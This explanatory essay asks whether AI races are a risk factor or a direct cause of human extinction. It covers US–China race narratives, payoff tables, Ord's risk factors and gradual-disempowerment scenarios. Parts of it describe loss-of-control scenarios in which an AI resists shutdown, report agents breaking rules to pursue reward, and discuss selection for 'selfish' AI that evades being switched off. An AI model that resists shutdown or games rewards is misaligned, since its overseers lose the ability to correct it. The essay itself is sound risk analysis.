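# Race dynamics as a risk factor versus a direct cause of AI extinction

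## AI races and the ways AI could cause extinction

An AI race is a competition between laboratories or states in which each gains by reaching a level of AI capability before the others. The laboratories are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, and the states are mainly the United States and China. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

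For at least a decade, researchers have warned that rivals in an AI race might neglect safety, lose control of what they build and thereby cause human extinction. They disagree about how much to blame the race rather than the AI systems, weapons or pathogens that would directly kill people.

### Races with and without a finish line

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because the first runner across the finish line wins for good, no matter who led at the halfway mark. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain unveiled the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany built dreadnoughts of its own, and Britain built more, but no single ship decided the race. Either side could reverse any loss later, but falling behind was always dangerous because the rival might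 attack while the gap lasted.

An AI race has a finish line only if someone can build a system that gives its first owner a lead nobody can close. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The usual account is that a laboratory would gain this lead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build successors that are better at it, and so on, perhaps reaching superintelligence within weeks or even hours. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* attributes much American talk of racing China to the view that whoever starts this process first wins.

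The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line. Their main evidence is how fast knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has since documented three Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. The economist Jason Furman also sees no finish line. In *Who'll Win AI Race?*, an interview in Homeland Security Newswire, he expects the competitors to be "constantly racing".

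These cases show that leads in AI have been short, but not that a short lead can never matter. A four-month lead matters little if the world has barely changed when the follower catches up, but it could be decisive if self-improvement runs its course in three weeks. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, but they argue that returns to research normally diminish, and that shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would hold the leader back until others caught up. They may well be right, but this is a forecast about a process nobody has observed from start to finish, and whether the race has a finish line depends on it.

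### Whether a race is under way

Senior American politicians mostly talk as if a race with China were a plain fact. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Donald Trump proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes the belief behind such remarks: the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, so maximum speed is the only rational policy. He thinks this belief needs closer examination.

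Even people who want to slow down reason this way. That same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace their progress. But he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from this limit. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody she asked had a clear answer.

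The doubts are mostly about China. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors had a commercial interest in promoting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, buying a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War".

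The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) states the contrast in its title. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese companies are rushing to build strong models but talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Kyle Chan gave a similar account in written testimony to a House select committee. Qian adds that Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on general measures of capability, and that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips.

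This evidence rests largely on what Chinese officials and executives say in public, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to that. China would look the same from outside if it had a secret programme. But they also point to American behaviour that fits badly with a race. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. That would be odd if Washington thought China was one step from permanent victory.

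None of this casts doubt on the race between companies. By March 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings, and Furman says that AI companies' valuations and investments are what one would expect from firms trying to take most of a market. The idea that China is racing can also affect American decisions even if it is false, because Johnson's argument against a moratorium can persuade anyone who believes China is racing. And the belief could become true. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American account of a race takes hold.

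### Extinction and its direct causes

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a dictatorship that uses superintelligence to rule forever while billions of people live on. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, as ÓhÉigeartaigh explicitly does in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks. The distinction matters for AI races because a permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes people fear from a race. Estimates of existential risk that include it will be higher than the probability that everyone dies.

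Killing everyone is hard because humans live in a very wide range of environments. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome whatever people did in response. The direct cause of extinction is the mechanism that kills people. The pathway is the full sequence of events that ends in extinction, and it is named after the direct cause. Four possible direct causes come up repeatedly in discussions of AI and extinction.

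In a **loss of control** scenario, AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Even without hostility toward people, a superintelligence might take the resources they live on or alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, which would kill everyone as a side effect. It would also have reason to prevent a shutdown, since being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal.

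ÓhÉigeartaigh calls this the AI scenario that researchers link most directly to extinction, but notes that many research leaders think it highly unlikely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that the systems they reviewed lacked the necessary capabilities, above all the ability to act alone over long periods. Their evidence predates December 2025. Ten months later, Rendall and colleagues cited investigations of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such behavior is still far short of a system that nobody can stop.

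**Engineered pathogens.** AI could help someone design and produce a disease far worse than any in nature. To cause extinction, it would have to infect nearly all humans and kill or sterilize nearly all of them. One proposed route is a pathogen that spreads without symptoms during a long incubation period, so that most people carry it before anyone notices. Another is "mirror" bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

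Estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered agent vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers considers it extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new AI models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

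**War between major powers.** A nuclear war would kill people first through blast and fire, then through famine as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops failed. One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, but other modellers expect much less smoke. Even the high estimate leaves a few billion people alive, and he concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity against the next threat. A war that killed everyone would probably have to involve weapons that do not yet exist, or a pathogen released during the fighting.

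In **gradual replacement**, people hand over economic, political and military roles to AI step by step until they no longer influence their own fate. They would die if land, energy and food then went to other uses and they had no wages, votes or armies to prevent it.

### Conditional probability, hazard rates and Nash equilibria

Arguments about how much a race adds to these dangers use a little mathematics. All the AI figures in the examples below are invented.

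A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Picture 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them there is an AI race, and 8 of those 40 end in extinction. In the other 60 there is no race, and 3 of them end in extinction. The probability of extinction given a race is 8/40, or 20%. Given no race it is 3/60, or 5%. Over all 100 futures it is 11%. In symbols,

P(extinction | race) = P(extinction and race) / P(race) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20.

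Something other than the race could explain the gap between 20% and 5%. Races may break out in the futures where powerful AI is easy to build, and AI that is easy to build may be dangerous even without a race.

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the hazard of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Now suppose that AI carries a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, until somebody finds a way to make it safe. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. If the hazard were 2% a year but the dangerous period lasted only five years, the total risk would also be about 9.6%. A higher hazard rate therefore does not necessarily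 mean a higher total risk, and anyone who claims that a race makes things worse has to consider both the hazard rate and how long the danger lasts.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In the example below, two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to test a new system fully or to hurry. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

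| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by testing. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by testing. A does better by hurrying either way, and so does B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry, although both laboratories would prefer that both test.

Small changes in the payoffs can change the equilibria. Suppose that hurrying while the other laboratory tests is worth only 2, because a hurried system might escape its makers. Both laboratories hurrying is still an equilibrium, but now so is both testing, since neither gains by hurrying instead. Each laboratory then hurries only if it expects the other to, so talk of a race could help start one.

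In both versions of the game, the laboratories choose how much to test, and nothing in the table kills anyone. A pathogen kills by infecting people, a nuclear war kills through fire and famine, and an uncontrolled AI would perhaps kill by taking what people need to live. A race has no such mechanism of its own, and companies in other industries compete for decades without endangering humanity. Yet Arbel and Tokson list human extinction among the possible harms of racing. In what sense, then, could a race cause extinction?

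## What makes something a risk factor rather than a direct cause

The most common answer is that an AI race is a risk factor, a term doctors use for things like smoking. Smokers die of diseases such as lung cancer and heart disease, which fewer people would get if nobody smoked. Public health researchers therefore count deaths by disease and also estimate how many would be avoided without a habit such as smoking. Toby Ord applied the same idea to existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

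### Ord's risk factors and security factors

*Existential risk factor*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, briefly gives Ord's definition. An existential risk factor increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor decreases it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) define a risk factor as a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely, or leave people less able to respond to one.

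Under either version of the definition, something can be both a risk and a risk factor. An asteroid on course for Earth increases the probability of a catastrophe, so by the short definition it is also a risk factor. Separating the two requires a way to tell whether something causes the catastrophe itself or only helps something else cause it.

Ord's main example is great-power war, a war between the most powerful states, like the two world wars. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he first divides the total existential risk among threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. He then imagines a guaranteed century without great-power war. He guesses that this would remove about a tenth of the total risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that such a war could push states to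 use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to spend more on inventing worse ones.

Ord suggests that better education might be a security factor, but he also calls this way of thinking dangerous because almost anything people already consider important can pass for a risk factor or a security factor. People who worry about extinction could then end up working on generic good causes that do little to prevent it. An AI race is much more specific than education, but anyone who calls it a risk factor still has to say which catastrophes it makes more likely, and how.

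Ord's definition covers every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. If racing made a permanent dictatorship more likely and did nothing else, it would be an existential risk factor but not a risk factor for extinction. A risk factor for extinction has to raise the probability that everyone dies, by making a direct cause more likely or harder to stop.

### The stages of a catastrophe

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, explains what "harder to stop" involves by dividing the process that leads to extinction into three stages, each with its own defence. At the origin, prevention fails and something starts to cause serious damage. During scaling, the response fails and the damage becomes global. In the endgame, humanity is not resilient enough, and the damage reaches everyone or leaves the survivors unable to carry on. In one of the paper's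 examples, terrorists release an engineered virus, it spreads from person to person, and infected people carry it everywhere humans live.

A danger has to get past all three defences, so they write its probability of causing extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of these halves the probability of extinction from that danger.

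Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then discuss "underlying risk factors", which weaken the defences but need not be able to kill everyone themselves. A regional war that never spreads can still damage the international cooperation that many defences depend on. They also give the example of the deadliest accident in the history of flying, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they crashed, which became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. The collision killed the passengers, but it would not have happened without the attack.

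An AI race would enter the formula in the same way as the attack on the other airport. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled AI has c = 30%, g = 50% and e = 10%, which makes p 1.5%. If racing laboratories test less, c might rise to 40%. If they also distrust each other too much to cooperate on shutting the system down, g might rise to 60%. These changes would raise p to 2.4%, making extinction 1.6 times as likely, even though the calculation has no separate row for people killed by the race itself.

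Ord is sceptical of a related kind of argument, in which two catastrophes strike together and wipe out a humanity that would have survived either alone. If each has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, the probability of both is only 1 in 10,000. This is a good reason to doubt many elaborate disaster stories, but it is a much weaker objection to stories that involve a race. A race can last for years, and one already exists between companies, so it would not take an unlikely coincidence for a race to be under way when something else goes wrong.

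### Present-day AI as a risk factor

Most writing on AI and existential risk is about systems far more capable than today's, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask how ordinary AI systems might affect the probability of catastrophe. They wrote before ChatGPT, and their examples are mostly recommendation algorithms, surveillance and cyberattacks. Such systems could raise the risk without killing anyone themselves. For instance, social media algorithms that reward outrage could polarise voters, and a polarised parliament may fail to pass laws against serious dangers. Misinformation could also make people refuse vaccines in the next pandemic.

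They treat an AI arms race as one such factor. It could discourage safety precautions, make international coordination harder and increase the pressure to build autonomous weapons. It could also divert money and attention from other dangers, as COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. They accept that companies may already be in such a race, but think one involving a private company is unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict. If so, a race between companies could cause deaths in fewer ways than a race between states, even if both led to equally careless engineering.

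Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw this as a diagram, with arrows from present-day AI through various social effects to six sources of existential risk. They tentatively single out tensions between states as especially important to study because these affect five of the six sources. This is speculative, as they admit, because an arrow shows that a connection might exist but not how strong it is. One strong connection to a likely catastrophe would matter more than five weak ones. The sixth source is a stable repressive regime, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

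The diagram also has factors that act on other factors. AI changes the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, which worsens relations between states. Worse relations contribute to an arms race, which makes it more likely that somebody builds an AI nobody can control. It isn't obvious where in such a chain the risk factors end and the direct cause begins.

### Three tests

There are at least three ways to draw the line.

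- The last-step test: does the thing kill everyone without any further event? If it does, it is a direct cause.
- The blocking test: does its effect vanish when somebody blocks the mediators, meaning the events through which it acts? If so, it is a factor.
- The counting test: does it act through several pathways or only one? If several, it is a factor.

Applied strictly to four cases, they give these results:

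| | Last-step test | Blocking test | Counting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | factor | factor | direct cause |
| Great-power war | factor | factor | factor |
| Misaligned AI that kills with a pathogen | factor | direct cause | unclear |
| AI race | factor | factor | factor |

Under the last-step test, nothing in the table is a direct cause, not even the asteroid. Ord compares the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid on the Earth to a pinprick. The danger comes from dust that rises into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The cold that follows shortens the growing season, and people starve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this scenario as an indirect risk because it ruins the environment people need rather than killing everyone outright. The misaligned AI is also only a factor under this test, since it is the pathogen that kills people. One could even say that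 the pathogen is only a factor in organ failure. The test isn't much use, because it puts an asteroid strike in the same class as poor schooling.

A looser version would allow intermediate steps, as long as each follows without something else going wrong. Dust, cold and hunger follow an asteroid impact unless somebody prevents them, so the asteroid becomes a direct cause. An AI that is out of control and set on killing people is also a direct cause, because no further accident is necessary. Great-power war remains a risk factor, since the two sides might never use nuclear weapons. A race does too, since a laboratory still has to build something dangerous and lose control of it. These results are sensible, but they depend on what counts as something else going wrong. Someone who thinks that rivals will almost inevitably cut corners until one of them loses control would see that loss of control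 as following from a race about as naturally as cold follows from an impact, and so might call the race a direct cause.

To illustrate the blocking test with invented numbers, suppose that a race raises the probability of extinction from 5% to 20%, and that three pathways account for all of it. The example omits gradual replacement for simplicity.

| | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
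| Loss of control | 3% | 14% |
| Engineered pathogen | 1% | 2% |
| War | 1% | 4% |
| Total | 5% | 20% |

Now suppose someone invents a cheap and reliable way to keep AI under control, and every laboratory uses it while the race goes on. The risk falls to 6% with a race and 2% without one, so the race adds 4 percentage points instead of 15. If people also find ways to stop the pathogens and the wars, the race adds nothing. If the race killed people by itself, some of the 15 points would remain even then.

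The misaligned AI, by contrast, is trying to kill people, so if they block the pathogen with vaccines or filtered air, it can look for another method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that deliberate actors in general can anticipate plans for survival and respond to them. Blocking one method may therefore hardly reduce the danger. In principle people could block every method, but an AI with no way left to harm anyone is more or less back under control.

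The blocking test wrongly classifies the asteroid as a risk factor. If people could feed themselves through years of darkness, the impact would kill many but would not threaten the species. Any cause would count as a risk factor if you blocked everything that follows from it. The test should therefore count an event as a mediator only if it could also happen without the thing being tested. A laboratory with no competitors could still lose control of an AI, and terrorists could release a pathogen in a world with no AI race, so the race is still a risk factor. An impact winter cannot happen without an impact, so the asteroid is a direct cause.

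Great-power war can therefore be either a risk factor or a direct cause. A dangerous pathogen can escape from a laboratory in peacetime, so a war that leads to the release of one is a risk factor. But a nuclear exchange between great powers is itself a great-power war, so in that case the war is the direct cause. This may be why war appears on lists of things that could kill everyone and is also Ord's main example of a risk factor.

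The counting test is close to how Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe risk factors, as things that weaken the defences against many classes of risk at once. The asteroid acts mainly through winter, while great-power war and an AI race each act through several pathways. The AI is hard to place because a pathogen, a famine and an attack with autonomous weapons could count as three pathways or as three methods within one.

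The more serious problem is that many factors have only one route to catastrophe. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, AI's effects on cybersecurity matter only because they worsen relations between states. By the counting test, cybersecurity would be a direct cause of catastrophe, which is plainly wrong. Counting pathways measures how broad an effect is, not how direct it is, though breadth is worth knowing if you want one policy to reduce many risks.

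### Is the line arbitrary?

Some people doubt that there is any line to find. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Part of the argument is about probability. If a race makes extinction more likely, then learning that humanity went extinct also makes it more likely that there was a race. In the earlier example of 100 futures, the probability of extinction is 11% overall and 20% given a race. The probability of a race is 40% overall but about 73% given extinction, because 8 of the 11 futures that end in extinction had a race. Both comparisons come down to the same inequality:

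P(race and extinction) > P(race) × P(extinction), or 0.08 > 0.044.

Swapping the two events changes nothing, so the inequality cannot show which of them is the factor.

The post also points out that many things are both risks and factors. Climate change might make the whole Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might leave people more vulnerable to something else. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord's rough guesses are 0.1% for climate change as an existential risk this century and between 0.1% and 1% for its contribution as a risk factor. Calling whatever happened last the direct cause doesn't settle the matter either. If a pandemic killed most of humanity and a war then caused the permanent collapse of civilization, the war would have come last, yet people usually call pandemics the risk and wars the factor.

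A reply beneath the post responds to the argument from probability. Pushing a sofa causes it to move, but the equation force = mass × acceleration has no direction and would hold just as well if the movement caused the push. Probabilities also don't show which event caused the other. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the reply distinguishes cause from effect by what someone manipulates and what changes as a result. If governments had stopped the race in those 100 futures, fewer of them might have ended in extinction, but if a vaccine had saved humanity at the last moment, the race would still have happened. So it is not arbitrary to say that racing leads to extinction and not the reverse.

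The reply concedes that whether it leads there directly is a separate question, and that people can speak of factors only relative to some framing. Someone who works on policy against biological threats will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one.

Whether people call an AI race a cause of extinction or a risk factor may depend partly on what they hope to change. An engineer who assumes that companies will compete whatever happens is likely to say that AI kills people because nobody has learned to control it, and that competition makes matters worse. A diplomat who assumes that control will remain difficult for decades is likely to say that people die because the laboratories would not wait. Both could accept the same account of what happened while disagreeing about which factor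 is the cause and which is background. People make similar choices when they explain fires. They usually blame the spark and take the oxygen for granted, but in a factory that is supposed to be free of oxygen, they would blame the leak that let it in.

The blocking test's result also depends on how the mediator is described, even when the physical events are the same. Ord observes that asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars all threaten humanity mainly through the same kind of winter. If the mediator is described as "an impact winter", it cannot happen without an asteroid, so the asteroid counts as a direct cause. If it is described as "several years without harvests", a volcano could cause it too, so the asteroid counts as a risk factor.

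The objection is correct that the line between a risk factor and a direct cause is a choice of description. The line is still useful, just as counting deaths by disease is useful even though one could count them by habit, but the same description must be applied throughout. If a war leads to the release of a pathogen and someone records the deaths under "war", they should also record a loss of control that a race led to under "race". If they record it under "loss of control" instead, wars will look more dangerous than races only because the two were counted differently.

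A risk factor is not necessarily less important than a direct cause. Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at far below 1%, but guesses that great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point of existential risk. Yet he complains that people who worry about existential risk tend to see someone working on asteroids as a colleague and someone defusing tensions between China and America as an outsider.

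### Which test suits a race

A race counts as a risk factor under all three tests, but the choice of test still matters. Under the last-step test almost everything is a factor, so we learn nothing about races in particular. Under the counting test, a race would no longer be a factor if racing turned out to increase only the danger of losing control. That shouldn't change the answer, because a race that could kill people only through loss of control would be no more direct a cause than one that could also kill them through war.

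The blocking test suits a race best, provided that the mediators could occur without one. Under this test, the claim that a race is only a risk factor could be false, because it implies that people could keep racing without any added risk of extinction if they had reliable defences against each direct cause. This is easy enough to imagine for loss of control. Laboratories with a dependable way to control AI could still compete over speed, price and customers, just as carmakers compete while all of them fit seat belts.

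One weakness of this test is that nobody has a complete list of mediators. Suppose we blocked all three pathways in the invented example and the risk was still 2 points higher with a race than without. Racing could be killing directly, or there could be a fourth pathway nobody has thought of. People have missed such pathways before. As Ord notes, nobody identified nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945 and people had talked a great deal about how they might end the world. The test can therefore support the claim that a race is a risk factor, but it cannot quite prove that a race is a direct cause.

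The test works less well for gradual replacement, where it is hard to block the mediator and leave the race running. A company may hand its decisions to AI because its rivals have, and an army may do so because a slower army would lose. A law forbidding these handovers would also end much of the competition, since replacing people with faster and cheaper machines is a large part of it. Without the competition, many of the handovers might never happen, so it is unclear whether the race and the thing that kills people are separate.

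## Whether competition or economic displacement could itself be the cause

Gradual replacement is the best argument that competition itself could kill everyone. It could happen if companies and states just kept choosing whatever helps them beat their rivals, even without a hostile AI, a pathogen or a war.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, illustrates this with a story about a "Production Web". Software companies start selling an assistant that automates management. Businesses that rely on it make faster and better deals, so others have to automate too or fall behind. Soon, mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities are trading with each other and need nothing from anyone else. People do well at first because these companies sell them goods very cheaply. By the time everyone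 realises the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and too important to people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow richer, so the strict countries relax their rules or decline. Everyone dies in every version, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since it keeps going when one member wanders off.

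One could explain such an extinction by listing what each company did. Critch thinks it is just as correct to say that competitive pressure to produce caused people to lose control and then go extinct. On that account, competition is the cause and the companies are interchangeable.

### The argument in five premises

Two other works supply much of the reasoning behind stories like this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary theory to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why economies and governments might stop serving people. Combined with Critch's essay, they support an argument with five premises:

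1. AI systems and the organisations that use them differ from one another, and the more successful ones spread.
2. Some of the traits that help them spread are bad for people.
3. Nobody can stop the competition or change what wins it.
4. Economies and governments look after people largely because they need people's work, and AI will end that need.
5. Once nobody needs their work, people will lose the land, energy and food that keep them alive.

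If all five premises are true, competition leads to extinction even if nobody wants it. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and critics have disputed several.

### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI meets all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

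The harder task is to show that the traits that spread will be bad for people. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps an AI system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose most companies instruct their AI not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors may copy it. People will also more often switch off systems that are easy to switch off, so those that remain will tend to be deeply embedded in power grids, finance and people's private lives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also calls AI selfish if it helps people build AI that is more capable but harder to understand, because this weakens human control.

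Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect every rule in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody can inspect modern neural networks this way, but companies use them because they work better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will give up obedience, which customers want.

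Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that animal breeding satisfies them too. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Developers likewise have some idea what a change will do before they make it, and they can borrow a rival's innovation or redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, even in a ruthless market. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive, or even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

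If people do choose which systems spread, that is a good answer to the claim that AI will evolve a drive to dominate. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Boudry restates his case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He treats instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to prevent its own shutdown, as a separate argument that rests on contested assumptions. If that argument is right, a single AI with no competitors could also be dangerous, so the argument does little to show that competition is the cause.

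The domestication reply works less well when buyers can't see a trait or don't mind it. Hendrycks points out that seeming useful can help a system spread as much as being useful, and people may well prefer a sycophantic system even though it is bad for them. More importantly, an AI that obeys its owner is not necessarily good for everyone else. A company could use a perfectly docile AI to replace all its workers. Kulveit and colleagues don't need AI to be selfish, because in their argument the successful companies and states spread, while each AI may do exactly what its operator asked. So a weaker form of the second premise still holds, in which organisations that pay to keep people involved may lose to organisations that don't.

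### Whether people could stop competing

In Critch's story, no company can afford to stop automating alone, but companies could stop together. Hendrycks accepts that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent natural selection from taking over.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that coordination might be fairly easy. Only a few states and companies lead in AI. If developers had learned to make AI trustworthy, Trump, Xi and the heads of the laboratories would have honest AI advisers, far more intelligent than any human, to warn them that they were about to lose everything. These leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the others for cheating. It is hard to see why they would keep competing until they had no power left.

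*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how efforts to stop or limit automation might fail. In its scenario, several countries agree to limit automation, but any country that cheats can take over world markets while the others struggle. Ordinary people don't revolt because automation makes their lives better at first. By the time the danger is obvious, shutting down the automated systems would collapse the economy.

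Better advice might not solve this problem. In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author says that even giving everyone a perfectly loyal AI representative might not be enough. For example, if local governments in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a threat they can't take back. The co-author is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

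Nobody has direct evidence on whether competition or economic displacement could itself cause human extinction. But keeping people alive requires much less agreement than keeping them in charge. Rivals could compete over almost everything and still leave enough farmland alone to feed everyone. Reserving it would keep a great deal of land from other uses, but an economy that had grown many times larger could probably manage without that land.

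Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance. In these stories, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements long before AI takes everyone's job.

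This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. An AI-run police force could predict protests and stop them early, and unlike human police, it would not refuse orders or side with the crowd. But until governments have such a force, they still depend on people who can refuse. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have the power to. Resistance could also be dangerous, because a fight over automation might kill a great many people even if it prevented gradual replacement. Jedlička expects that AI might lead to major social conflict, and in one of Critch's versions governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war.

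### From lost jobs to lost food

Kulveit and colleagues explain how economic displacement, in which AI takes people's jobs and with them their income, could lead to human extinction, though it is usually thought of as a social problem. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The economy produces what people need because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because they can work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for instance, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI might do both.

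The path from there to extinction has several steps, and people could break the chain at each of them.

| Step | What could break the chain | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all work more cheaply, and wages collapse | Laws that keep some jobs for people | Countries without such laws gain an advantage |
| Most people have no income | Income from shares and land, or payments funded by taxes on AI | Many people own little, and governments might not pay |
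| Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to fight no longer worry governments | Elections, courts and constitutional rights | A government with AI police and soldiers could ignore them |
| Other uses take the land, energy and supply chains that feed people | Property rights, or farmland reserved for food | AI systems or governments could take the land by force |

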